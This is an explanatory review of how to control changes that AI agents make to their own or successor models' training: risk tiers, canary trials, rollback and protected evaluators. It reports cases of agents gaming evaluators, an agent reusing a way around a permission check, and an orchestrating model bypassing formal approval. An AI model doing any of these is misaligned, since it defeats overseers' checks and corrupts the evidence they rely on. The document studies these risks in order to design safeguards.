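# Risk tiers, monitoring, rollback and risk budgets for changes that AI systems make to their own training

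## What AI systems now change in their own training

A training pipeline is the code, data, reward signals, settings and tests used to produce and evaluate an AI model. People used to make every change to it by hand. Now AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with access to tools and files, propose many of the changes and sometimes apply them without human review. Such an edit, whether to a pipeline or directly to a model or agent, is called an automated change.

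No agreed standard sets which automated changes may proceed unattended, which need a trial run or a person's approval, or how much risk a long series of changes may accumulate. Most of the literature is preprints from 2025 and 2026, so it matters whether a claim is a proposal, a proof under stated assumptions, a simulation or a result from a working system.

### The parts of a pipeline

The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) divides the cycle by which a model can improve itself into acquiring data, selecting data, optimising the weights, refining answers during use, and evaluation. Anyone guarding such a cycle also cares about its logs and permissions.

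Settings are the numbers that control training. The best known is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update. In the simplest form of training, the update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $g$ for the gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest) and $\eta$ for the learning rate. If $\eta$ is too high, the error can grow instead of shrinking, and if it is too low, the run wastes computation.

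An edit to the data changes what the model learns from, and a bad edit can go unnoticed because it doesn't necessarily crash anything. For example, a filter meant to remove faulty problems can also remove a whole subject. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader gives each one a score as its reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so changing the grader changes the task the model learns.

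The evaluator is the test, grader or judge model that scores the result. Editing it changes what people believe about the model without changing the model itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines self-improvement as getting better according to some evaluator, so a system that rewrites its evaluator also changes what counts as progress. Logging determines what people can reconstruct afterwards, and permissions determine which of the other parts an agent can write to.

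Five edits, lettered for reference, cover most of this range:

- (a) lower the learning rate
- (b) change a data filter
- (c) reweight the reward, say by counting brevity for more and correctness for less
- (d) replace part of the evaluator, say by swapping one judge model for another
- (e) reduce logging, say to save storage

In edit (a), an agent might propose lowering a run's learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The version now in use is the incumbent, and the version with the lower rate is the candidate. An evaluator, perhaps a fixed set of test problems, scores both. The gate is the rule that turns the scores into a decision, for instance "adopt the candidate if it is at least one point ahead after twenty steps". If the adopted version later goes wrong, a rollback restores the old rate and the checkpoint, which is the copy of the weights that the pipeline saved before the change.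 Scores are noisy, so a gate like this will sometimes admit a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, or worse.

### Three kinds of self-improvement

People use "self-improving AI" for at least three different things, and the differences matter for control.

An AI system can edit the training pipeline of another model, which may be its own successor. The edit takes effect through training, so its consequences can be hard to infer from the edit itself. An agent can also edit its own harness, which is everything around the model that makes it an agent, such as prompts, memory, tools and stopping rules. This leaves the weights unchanged, and a person can open the files to see what was edited. A model can also edit its own weights. These edits change values among billions of numbers, though the program that makes them may be short and readable.

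Some systems fit more than one of these categories. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote its own training examples and its own instructions for the update, and ordinary fine-tuning then changed its weights. The model edited its training pipeline, which changed its weights only indirectly.

Chen and colleagues sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 along similar lines. They put 393 under improvement during deployment, which includes harness edits, 340 under training on signals that the system generates, 318 under the evaluator and 139 under automated research. In nearly all of the papers, a person still audits outcomes. They add that outsiders know only what the leading laboratories choose to publish about their own practice, which is a serious gap because the most advanced work happens there.

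### AutoRL: editing a run while it is under way

The clearest published example of an AI system editing a live training pipeline is *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the Chinese company Meituan and three universities. *AutoRL* describes eight language-model agents that supervise a reinforcement-learning run and revise it without stopping for human approval of each change. The agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol or on glm-5.2, and the models being trained were smaller ones from the Qwen3 and LongCat families, so strictly speaking the agents were editing other models' training rather than their own.

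A cycle goes like this:

1. A researcher sets the starting model, the training data, the objective, the computing budget and the kinds of change that are allowed. The evaluation protocol stays fixed throughout.
2. Four "Perceptors" watch the run. One follows gradients and losses, one reads the model's answers and rewards, one tracks evaluation scores, and one looks for stalls and crashes. If none of them reports a problem, training simply continues.
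3. When one does, three "Proposers" receive the same frozen evidence and diagnose it independently. They then criticise, merge or withdraw one another's proposals over at most five rounds. They can test code on ordinary processors, using copies of the files and stored answers, which costs no GPU time. A ranking and then a vote produce a recommendation.
4. An "Orchestrator" approves, defers or rejects the recommendation, or asks for more evidence.
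5. After an approved change, the Orchestrator compares the run with a reference from before it and keeps, revises or withdraws the change.

Approved changes enter the run in one of two ways. The state of the run is $(\theta, z, c)$, where $\theta$ is the weights, $z$ is the running state (such as the optimiser's memory) and $c$ is the configuration. A HOT change alters only $c$ while the run continues, and can be used to adjust a coefficient. A COLD change stops the run, reloads $\theta$ and $z$ from a checkpoint, and continues with the altered $c$. Edits to the training code require a COLD change.

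In one experiment, the team trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights, on 17,390 mathematics problems. The agents changed nothing for the first 100 steps. Then they fixed a grader that was mismatching multiple-choice answers, raised a coefficient that encourages varied output in small increments, and added a penalty of 0.02 for wrong answers that repeated in loops. Accuracy on the monitoring problems peaked at 41.58%, compared with 31.32% for a run that started identically but kept the original recipe. Comparing the runs at the same step is fairer than comparing their peaks, and at step 190 accuracy was 37.89% with the agents' changes and 30.26% without them.

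The trained model then beat the unchanged recipe on all nine benchmarks, most notably on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, where it scored 66.67% against 46.67%. These results call for some caution because the 190 monitoring problems came from four of the nine benchmarks, including AIME 2024. The agents saw only aggregate scores and sanitised reports, but they used those scores to guide their decisions throughout the run. On the five benchmarks outside the monitoring set, the gains ranged from 1.08 to 9.75 points. The comparison also seems to rest on a single run per method.

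A second experiment started from a deliberately weak recipe for LongCat-Flash-Lite. Over 64 steps, the supervised run rose from 65.53% to 73.16%, while the unchanged run fell to 56.05%. Most of the changes that Tang and colleagues highlight in this experiment repaired the training grader.

A third run trained a coding agent on 224 GPUs for 14.7 days and recovered from eleven failures. The agent's success rate on software tasks rose from 52.29% to a peak of 65.13% and ended at 63.20%. Seven of the eleven recoveries were plain restarts from a checkpoint, so the agents' diagnostic skill doesn't account for all eleven. One of the other four was almost identical to edit (a). After repeated numerical failures, the agents cut the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. They turned on a higher-precision option at the same time, but it crashed the next attempt, so they removed it and kept the other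 changes.

The records of the Qwen3-4B run also give a rare count of what such a system tries to change:

| Kind of change | Proposed | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Grading and data | 110 | 10 |
| Parameter tuning | 12 | 9 |
| New reward terms | 5 | 1 |
| New learning rules | 3 | 0 |
| Extra diagnostics | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 131 | 20 |

More than half of the adopted changes were to the grading, the data or the reward. Judging by this one run on one task, the typical automated change is much more consequential than a small adjustment to a learning rate. Edits (d) and (e) do not appear because the task prohibited changes to the evaluator and the only proposal about logging was to add some.

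The agents later withdrew four of the twenty changes. They switched each setting back while the run continued, so the weights kept the effects of training under the withdrawn settings. For comparison, Tang and colleagues gave the same job to Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. It applied six changes and withdrew three. Because it returned to old checkpoints, 122 of its 273 steps repeated earlier ones.

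In one run described in the appendix, with glm-5.2 as supervisor, a Proposer drafted a change to remove a penalty for truncated answers. The draft would sometimes have accidentally removed the penalty for repetition too. Another agent traced the fault and the group fixed it before the change went live, so the review process caught the error as intended. But missing metadata had blocked the formal approval of that recommendation and one other, and the Orchestrator reviewed both directly and approved them. Nothing bad seems to have followed, but the gate in AutoRL is itself a language model and can bypass the formal approval requirements.

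### A model that edited its own weights

Direct editing of weights is newer, and there is less evidence about it. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers to practice problems and a Python session that blocked gradients and optimisers. The model could run itself up to twenty times to test an edit. In the main set of sessions, software outside the model's control then tested the edit once on reserved problems, and the model decided whether to submit it.

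In five of eight such sessions the model withdrew, and in the other three it made an edit. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points, from 57.2% to 63.8%, on 490 mathematics problems that the model had not seen. It made the same change to a parameter in many layers, after which fewer answers hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion. The gain may therefore come more from finishing answers than from better mathematics. Each session started from the original weights, so gains do not accumulate across sessions. Without the outside test, the model's edit gained only 1.1 points. Among smaller models of the same family, those with four and nine billion weights broke themselves with random changes, and the others made no edit.

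The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from the newspaper's automated newsroom, reported no independent replication as of 26 November 2026. It also noted that Fan and colleagues want a person to confirm every self-made model after a safety evaluation, though their measurements cover only accuracy and whether answers finish. So far there is one result, from one model family, on mathematics and a repair task.

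### How much of the work AI does at the laboratories

Figures for the large laboratories are harder to interpret because most come from the laboratories themselves. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

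Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, meaning that it completed most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were active at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked their actions before execution and blocked about one decision in 47,000.

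Claude also did the measuring. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (Vlădescu, 2026) describes one agent that searched internal messages and documents for about 15,000 tasks, another that investigated how people and AI had done them, and a third that rated the AI's contribution. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Neither percentage isolates edits to training pipelines, because the first covers all merged code and the second covers all AI R&D tasks.

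METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic with access to confidential material. It found that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times faster on benchmarks since October 2025 than before, and attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. The 95% interval for the 1.9 figure is 1.5 to 2.8. METR also judged that AI was not yet making highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reported that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to take more on trust than usual.

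In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that several leading laboratories report that AI writes most of their new code. They know of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, and they found no systematic reporting across the industry on how much of the research is done by AI.

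### Four views on control

Proposals for controlling automated changes take four approaches. One would sort changes into risk tiers by the part of the pipeline they affect, so that lowering the learning rate would need little more than a log entry, while a new evaluator would need a person's approval. Another would put the evaluator, logs and permissions in a protected layer that the system cannot write to, however good its record. A third would set an error budget, which is a fixed limit on the total probability of ever adopting a change that fails its requirement, and deduct from it with each decision. The fourth would monitor whole training runs, with the power to stop them, because some people doubt that judging edits one at a time can keep up with the changes.

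## The case for sorting changes by what they touch

The argument for risk tiers starts from the limited time people have to review changes. The agents in AutoRL proposed 131 changes during one run on one small model. A reviewer who spent fifteen minutes on each would need about 33 hours, and a laboratory has many runs going at once. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) describes the same problem on commercial platforms that host many agents. As the number of agents grows, people can't keep up by hand with finding faults in the agents' records, revising the agents and checking the revisions.

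*AskALCF* (2026) describes a support assistant for supercomputer users whose human reviewers keep authority over every change that reaches production. This works while proposals are few. Once there are too many, reviewers either delay harmless edits or start approving changes they haven't read properly. The second is probably worse, because the logged approvals then mean very little.

A risk tier is a class of changes that must all pass the same controls. With tiers, people spend their time on the changes that could do the most damage, and automatic checks handle the rest.

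People who make this case usually assume that most edits are harmless. This is plausible, but no published count seems to establish it for training pipelines, and the nearest evidence is mixed. AutoRL's agents later withdrew four of the twenty changes they had adopted. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulated an automated credit-screening system that revised its own rules after a regulator changed the requirements. When the system kept any edit that reduced the errors visible in recent cases, it adopted 309 harmful changes over 90 runs. In 49 of those runs, it ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. The edits were random choices from a fixed list, so the count doesn't measure how often a language model would propose something harmful, but it does show that ordinary-looking edits can do damage when the check on them is poor.

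The case for tiers can rest on a weaker assumption, though, which is that low-tier changes may fail fairly often as long as each failure does little damage and is easy to notice. A badly chosen learning rate wastes some computation and usually shows up in the training curves, so it matters less whether such edits are right nine times in ten or six times in ten.

### Lonkar's three tiers

In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) proposes an explicit set of tiers for changes that an agent makes to its own configuration, such as its prompts, memory, tools and workflows. Lonkar tested the statistical part in simulation and does not claim to have validated the scheme on a real agent. He thinks the same principles can apply to changes in model weights, but that those changes may need extra controls, for example on where the training data came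 from.

His examples of the tiers are:

- **Low impact:** a change of wording, or a new order for non-critical retrieval preferences, with permissions and tool interfaces left as they were.
- **Medium impact:** a change to how the agent retrieves memories, routes tasks or carries out a workflow with several steps.
- **High impact:** a change to sensitive-data access, permission to act on outside systems, financial or operational workflows, or control logic that matters for safety.

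Lonkar offers these classes as illustrations and expects each organisation to define its own. The tier determines the scope and length of the canary (the limited trial of a candidate), the level of approval the change needs and who has the authority to roll it back. A higher tier can also bring stricter margins, mandatory human approval and more capabilities that the candidate must not degrade.

If a candidate breaks a rule on tool permissions or data access, a large improvement elsewhere can't make up for it. Lonkar would let a trained classifier help with triage, but not be the only thing enforcing a requirement whose violation would be unacceptable. This matters for tiers because the obvious way to sort thousands of edits with little effort is to have a language model do it.

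### From candidate to committed

In Lonkar's scheme, a change passes through four states before it becomes permanent. Edit (b), the changed data filter, can serve as an example.

1. **Candidate.** The agent writes the new filter and the system freezes it. From here on, any further edit creates a new candidate.
2. **Audit-passed.** The frozen filter has cleared a statistical test on fresh data and has passed every mandatory check.
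3. **Canary.** The filter runs at limited scale, under conditions for stopping that people set beforehand.
4. **Committed.** The filter has met the canary's criteria and replaces the incumbent.

A candidate that fails the audit goes no further, and if one fails the canary, the incumbent is restored. An audit can also be inconclusive, when the data show neither a sufficient gain nor a clear loss. The incumbent stays then too, but Lonkar wants the log to distinguish inconclusive audits from failed ones, because an inconclusive candidate may deserve a larger test. Similarly, when a decision needs a person, Wang and Qi's platform records a refusal and the missing condition, so the change doesn't sit unnoticed in a queue.

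The operator can limit a canary by restricting the share of requests that reach the candidate, the users who see it, the tools it may call, the data it may read, or its running time and computing budget. For an agent that only summarises documents, limiting it to a small share of requests may be enough. An agent that can alter records may need a shadow mode, in which nobody carries out its decisions, or a person who approves each action.

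Every canary also needs a stopping condition and someone with the authority to stop it. Lonkar wants the controller that stops it to be independent of the candidate. He also rules out changing the candidate during the canary, because the version being observed would no longer be the one that passed the audit. If people check the results repeatedly, they need either fixed operational limits or a statistical method designed for repeated checks, because each extra check is another chance to see a good result by luck.

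A training run has no user traffic to divide, so the natural canary is a short branch that starts from a saved checkpoint and trains with the changed filter while the main run continues with the old one. This takes extra computation. AutoRL's agents skip this stage and judge an approved change by its effect on the live run, which in Lonkar's terms is close to committing the change before running the canary.

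### Why the tier has to come before the results

Lonkar requires the organisation to assign the tier and its requirements before anyone evaluates the candidate. One reason is that choosing the tier after seeing the result makes a useless change more likely to pass. Suppose that a low-tier change needs a measured gain of one point, a high-tier change needs two, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of one point. A useless change then passes the high-tier test about 2.3% of the time and the low-tier test about 16% of the time. If a team sees a gain of 1.4 points and then decides that a high-tier change was low-tier all along, it has effectively given that change the easier test. This can happen without dishonesty, because many edits are hard to classify and a promising result makes the lenient classification more attractive.

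Edits that exploit a weakness in the evaluator will tend to score well. If good scores lead to lighter controls, these edits will get the least scrutiny even though they need the most. Moving a change to a higher tier after a strange result is much less worrying, since it can only make adoption harder.

### What should decide the tier

Lonkar's examples show what high impact looks like, but he doesn't give a procedure for working it out. Other recent proposals suggest four criteria.

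**The component touched** is the easiest criterion to apply. Software can read it from the list of edited files before anything runs, and a rule such as "any edit to the evaluator's folder is high-tier" needs no judgement about the edit's merits. The size of the edit is a poor substitute. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) point out in *Discovery Foundation Models* that the most dangerous updates aren't necessarily the largest code changes. Their example is a benchmark generator that silently stops producing difficult cases. Scores would then rise even though the system hadn't improved.

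**Reach**, which Yang, Yin and Wu call the "radius of effect", is how far the effects of a change can spread. A temporary script affects one branch of a research project, a new rule for when to use a stored skill can affect many tasks, and a changed evaluator or permission can affect the whole system. They therefore propose a lower threshold for temporary analysis code than for long-term memory, evaluators, permissions or interfaces to experiments. They write about AI systems for scientific discovery, and they argue for this ordering without testing it.

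For training, the most important kind of reach is into later models. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two coding agents that come across the same way around a permission check. One uses it in a single answer and keeps nothing. The other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high task score and uses it again in later work. A model trained on records of that work may learn the same shortcut, and deleting the skill would then leave the model unchanged. Both agents made the same initial mistake, so a scheme based only on that mistake would put them in the same tier.

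**The effect on later evidence** separates the evaluator and the logs from everything else. If an agent chooses a bad learning rate, a working evaluator can detect the damage, but a bad evaluator affects the detection of every later mistake, including mistakes in edits that would otherwise be low-tier. Gong and colleagues want stronger verification for changes to evaluators and to the procedures that produce updates, with approval from an authority that the update can't modify or replace. Some people would ban the system from making such edits at all.

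Wang and Qi develop the criterion of **reversibility** in most detail. They ask whether undoing a change needs a new approval. If the system kept the old version, undoing the change is a plain write and $g = 0$. If the old version is gone, as after fine-tuning a model in place without a saved checkpoint, someone has to produce a new change that reverses the first. The new change must pass the same checker that wrongly approved the first, so $g = 1$.

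Their rule combines this with the quality of the checker. A change may go live without a person only if

$$g = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma \ge \sigma_{\min},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how well the checker agrees with a trusted reference. It is a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, and a checker that always gives the same verdict scores zero. Plain accuracy would hide that problem. In their test on 80 records of an airline-booking agent, 38 were successes, so a checker that approved everything would have been right almost half the time. A language-model judge let through 4 of the 42 failures and rejected 8 of the 38 successes, which gives $\sigma = 0.70$. Wang and Qi don't give a universal value for $\sigma_{\min}$, because the right threshold depends on the platform and on the cost of a bad change. If nobody has measured $\sigma$, the platform refuses to proceed alone.

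They had a practical reason for this last condition. On their platform, a language-model judge scores the diversity of a training set before fine-tuning and is supposed to penalise sets dominated by a few tasks. In the configuration they had deployed, it returned 0.250 in all 40 test runs, however unbalanced the set was. Nine of 37 configurations were completely insensitive in the same way, all of them using the smallest of the three judge models. The judge had appeared to be working because it always returned a score and never reported an error.

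As a result, the platform lets prompt, tool and skill edits run unattended but requires a person's approval for weight updates, even though it can restore the earlier weights. A filter for training data has no workable checker and is off by default. Wang and Qi tested the rule's assumptions only on prompt edits, so the other classifications follow from their definitions. They also excluded agents that deliberately try to evade the checks.

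Under this approach, a tier need not be permanent. A data filter could move to a lower tier if someone built a good checker for it and measured how well the checker worked. But Wang and Qi don't allow a strong checker to compensate for an irreversible change, or easy reversal to compensate for a weak checker. The same reasoning suggests that a change should take the highest tier that any of the four criteria assigns to it. If the criteria were averaged, an edit that disabled the logs could get a middling score because it was small and easy to reverse.

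### Prompts, weights and the disagreement over persistence

Roitman's textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) ranks self-improvement by what changes and how long the change lasts. The risk is low when an agent chooses or combines existing skills, which affects a single session. It is medium when the agent adds a new skill to a permanent library, high when it edits its own system prompt, and very high when it updates its weights or architecture. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) also orders its levels of self-improvement by permanence, starting with written lessons that the agent stores and looks up later.

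Roitman treats prompt self-editing as a research capability that needs exceptional justification, while Wang and Qi allow it to run unattended if the checker is good enough. They disagree because they judge risk differently. Roitman considers a changed prompt risky because it persists until someone changes it back. Wang and Qi consider it safe because changing it back takes only one write.

Persistence seems the weaker guide when a saved copy exists, because someone can restore that copy at any time. But prompt edits also carry risk. In Wang and Qi's experiment, three approved prompt edits changed the outcome on 17% of tasks beyond normal variation, and some of those tasks went from success to failure. This supports a middle position in which prompt edits don't need human approval but do need a canary release before they reach everyone.

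There is more agreement about weights. Roitman says that current production systems should treat weight-level self-modification as out of scope. Akhtyamov explains that reviewers expect a change to have a cause, a test, an approver and a way to undo it. They can compare the text of a harness edit with the previous version, but a weight update doesn't break down into named changes. He would let a credit-screening system edit only its harness, and he accepts that the system can then never learn anything its instructions and components can't express.

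*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), which describes an agent that rewrites its own code but not its weights, similarly predicts higher risk if the weights change too. It says monitoring alone would clearly be inadequate in that case.

Researchers are experimenting with weight edits anyway. Besides the mathematics model that Fan and colleagues studied, *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that works on its own weights each night. It keeps a change only after tests on reserved practice tasks confirm it, and it has kept one edit so far. So a weight edit can go through a gate like any other change, but the reviewer has no readable account of what the edit does.

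A training pipeline can't follow Roitman's rule literally, since the purpose of training is to change weights. The closest equivalent would be to let agents edit only the recipe and forbid them from writing weights directly. Edit (a) is then a change to one number that anyone can read, and ordinary training computes the new weights. The reviewer can see exactly what the agent changed, though not all the effects it will have.

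Edits outside the weights are not always low-tier. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that frozen weights are not enough to make a self-editing system predictable. Suppose unreliable tests prevent a coding agent from checking certain repairs, so it writes a diagnostic script that gets around the problem. The script itself is harmless and easy to delete, but it is available in every later round and lets the agent validate and adopt repairs that it couldn't before. Under the reach criterion, a new tool that enlarges the set of changes the agent can make in this way belongs in a higher tier than a change of wording.

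### The five edits sorted

The table applies the four criteria to the five example edits. It is an illustration, not a published standard. All the thresholds are invented, and a real pipeline would need thresholds based on its own noise levels.

| Edit | Tier | Monitoring | Warning trigger | Rollback trigger | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Lower the learning rate | Low | Loss, gradients and score on fixed problems | Score 1 point below the incumbent at the same step | Score 2 points below at two checks in a row, or a numerical failure | Automatic gate, with a log entry |
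| (b) Change a data filter | Medium | Share of items removed in each subject, plus a hand-read sample | Any subject loses 5% of its items | Any subject loses 20% of its items, or its score falls by 2 points | Automatic gate for the canary, an engineer before commitment |
| (c) Reweight the reward | High | Correctness and answer length, measured separately from the reward | Reward rises for 20 steps while correctness doesn't | Correctness falls by 1 point | The researcher responsible for the objective, before the canary |
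| (d) Replace part of the evaluator | High | Old and new judges score the same answers, including a set that people have labelled | The judges disagree on 2% of answers | The new judge agrees with the human labels less often than the old one | Someone outside the team that runs the agents, before the canary |
| (e) Reduce logging | High | Full and reduced logs run side by side | An investigator needs the full log for a routine question | The reduced log can't establish who changed what, and when | The person responsible for audits, before any logging stops |

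Edit (a) is low-tier only if the pipeline has saved a checkpoint and makes the change separately from other edits. A bundle of edits should take the tier of its riskiest edit, and AutoRL's agents bundled their cut with the higher-precision option that failed.

The data filter is harder to place in a tier. An engineer can restore the old filter and an old checkpoint, which suggests a medium tier, but any model already trained on the filtered data keeps the effects. Wang and Qi left their filter switched off, which is stricter than the table. A pipeline without a reliable way to inspect the removed items should probably leave its filter off too.

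Edit (c) is high-tier because it changes what the model is learning to do. The new reward can't be used to evaluate itself, so monitoring has to measure correctness separately from the reward. Edit (d) has the same problem, but it is more serious because the evaluator is also used to assess every other edit. The old evaluator therefore keeps scoring during the canary.

Edit (e) permanently loses data, although it looks like the least important of the five. It saves storage, doesn't change the model and takes seconds to reverse, but turning the logs back on doesn't recover the events that went unrecorded in the meantime. That loss is what matters, so the canary keeps the full log until someone has shown that the reduced one is good enough.

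The Qwen3-4B run in AutoRL gives a rough idea of how much sorting changes into tiers would reduce human review. Of the twenty adopted changes, the nine parameter changes would mostly be low-tier, and the other eleven would need a person at some point. Tiers would therefore cut the number of human decisions from twenty to about eleven, a useful but modest reduction. If people had to review proposals before the agents filtered them, tiers would reduce the work very little, because only 12 of the 131 proposals were parameter tuning. The reduction would be larger in a pipeline whose agents mostly adjusted settings.

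### Two legal schemes that classify changes in advance

Regulators of finished products already face a version of this problem. Two laws solve it by letting the manufacturer agree on a class of changes beforehand.

In the United States, a company that significantly changes an authorised medical device normally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets the company submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Later changes that stay within the authorised plan need no new submission.

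The FDA's final guidance on AI-enabled devices, from December 2024, recommends three parts for such a plan:

- The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes that the company intends to make.
- The **modification protocol** explains how the company will manage data, retrain the model, test its performance against fixed criteria and release the update.
- The **impact assessment** covers the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes together.

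A plan might cover retraining on new data to improve accuracy, or accepting images from an additional type of scanner. The device has to stay within its intended use. The guidance covers updates that software applies automatically as well as those that people apply. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission, so the company can't use the plan to widen its own permissions.

None of this applies to the training of a frontier model that isn't part of a medical device. It would also be difficult to copy directly, because a general-purpose model has nothing comparable to the intended use that limits which changes to a device are acceptable. The plan also has to name its changes in advance, but AutoRL's agents invented theirs in response to faults that appeared during the run. A laboratory could perhaps authorise a class such as "repairs to answer matching, tested against human-labelled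 answers", but it couldn't have listed the particular repair.

Under Article 43(4) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, which is the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after a system has gone on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

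The same article makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system and its performance does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This resembles Lonkar's requirement to fix the tier before the results are known, because the provider has to specify what may change before it knows which changes will be convenient.

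The EU AI Act's rule on substantial modification doesn't cover most of what happens in frontier training. It applies to high-risk systems that are already on the market or in service, so an agent that edits an unreleased model's reward or data doesn't trigger it. The Act covers general-purpose models through a separate set of obligations.

Coverage is uneven even for released systems. The Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and Akhtyamov maps his credit-screening design onto its provisions, but no supervisor has reviewed that mapping. US bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026 and placed generative and agentic AI outside its scope, so a US bank with a self-editing credit agent can't use that guidance to classify the agent's edits.

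## The case for keeping the checks out of the system's reach

Under a tier scheme, an agent may propose a new evaluator as long as a person approves it. People who favour a protected layer would not let the agent make that edit at all, because approval depends on evidence. Someone who approves a new data filter looks at scores and logs, and if the agent could have altered either, the approval doesn't mean much. Finer tiers don't help, because the evidence for every tier comes from the same evaluator and the same logs. *L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime for self-improving agents, states the basic worry that an agent that can change the evaluator can raise its score by changing what the evaluator rewards.

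A system's own tests can overrate its work even when it isn't trying to cheat. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to play Atari games. Each model also wrote the tests for its program and revised both over ten rounds. The researchers recorded the real game scores, which the models never saw. In Pong, six of the seven models ended with programs that lost every point, slightly worse than random play. Those programs scored between 0.83 and 1.00 out of 1 on the models' own tests. Tests like these can be too easy or rest on the same mistaken assumptions as the program.

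Guo and colleagues then added a hidden audit. In each round, software outside the model's control played the candidate and the incumbent on hidden versions of the game. If the candidate scored $c$ and the incumbent $b$, the software accepted the candidate when

$$c \ge b - \max(\delta_{\min}, \rho\,|b|),$$

where $\delta_{\min}$ and $\rho$ set how large a drop it tolerates. The model learned only whether the software had accepted the candidate. After a rejection, both the program and its tests went back to the previous version. The table gives the final scores in Breakout, where random play scores 1.7 and a human reference player 30.5.

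| Model | No gate | Model's own tests as the gate | Hidden audit | Audit with scores shown to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

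The hidden audit beat the unprotected version for all six models, but each figure averages only three runs, and some were far apart (Doubao's 35.1 has a half-range of 26). For MiniMax, a gate that used the model's own tests did almost as well, so most of MiniMax's gain may come from the ability to return to an earlier version. Judging by the last column, secrecy also seems to matter, at least for Doubao and GPT-5.5.

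Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on gates that use only evidence the agent can see. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of that evidence when a candidate is no worse than the incumbent, and $P_-$ the distribution when it is worse. If $\alpha$ is the gate's rate of false rejection and $\beta$ its rate of false acceptance, then

$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If that difference is only 0.1, the two error rates add up to at least 0.9, so at least one of them is 45% or more. Asking the agent to look harder at the same evidence can't fix this. An outside check helps only if it tells good and bad candidates apart better than the agent's own evidence does.

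### What belongs in the protected layer

Seven parts come up repeatedly in these designs, each for a different reason:

| Part | What could happen if the system could edit it |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | A lenient test makes every later change look like an improvement. |
| Hidden test data | The system could swap hard cases for easy ones. Even reading the data lets it fit its changes to the answers. |
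| Acceptance rule | A lower threshold admits changes that an accurate score would have stopped. |
| Budget records | A reset counter gives the system more attempts, or more money, than anyone agreed to. |
| Logs | People can't reconstruct who changed what, including changes to the other six parts. |
| Permissions | The system could give itself write access to everything else in this table. |
| Rollback mechanism | A bad change could delete the saved versions that people need to undo it. |

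The list of components the system can't change shouldn't include everything that produces a score. AutoRL's agents could repair the grader that produced the training reward but couldn't change the evaluation protocol. That boundary seems right, because a ban on changing any grader would have blocked useful repairs.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, sets a similar limit. Its agents could rewrite their own code, including the code that proposes further rewrites, but they could not change the evaluator, the task data, the underlying language model or the number of iterations. This was partly to stop them from gaming the evaluation. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the evaluator and the budget accounts beyond the reach of any candidate.

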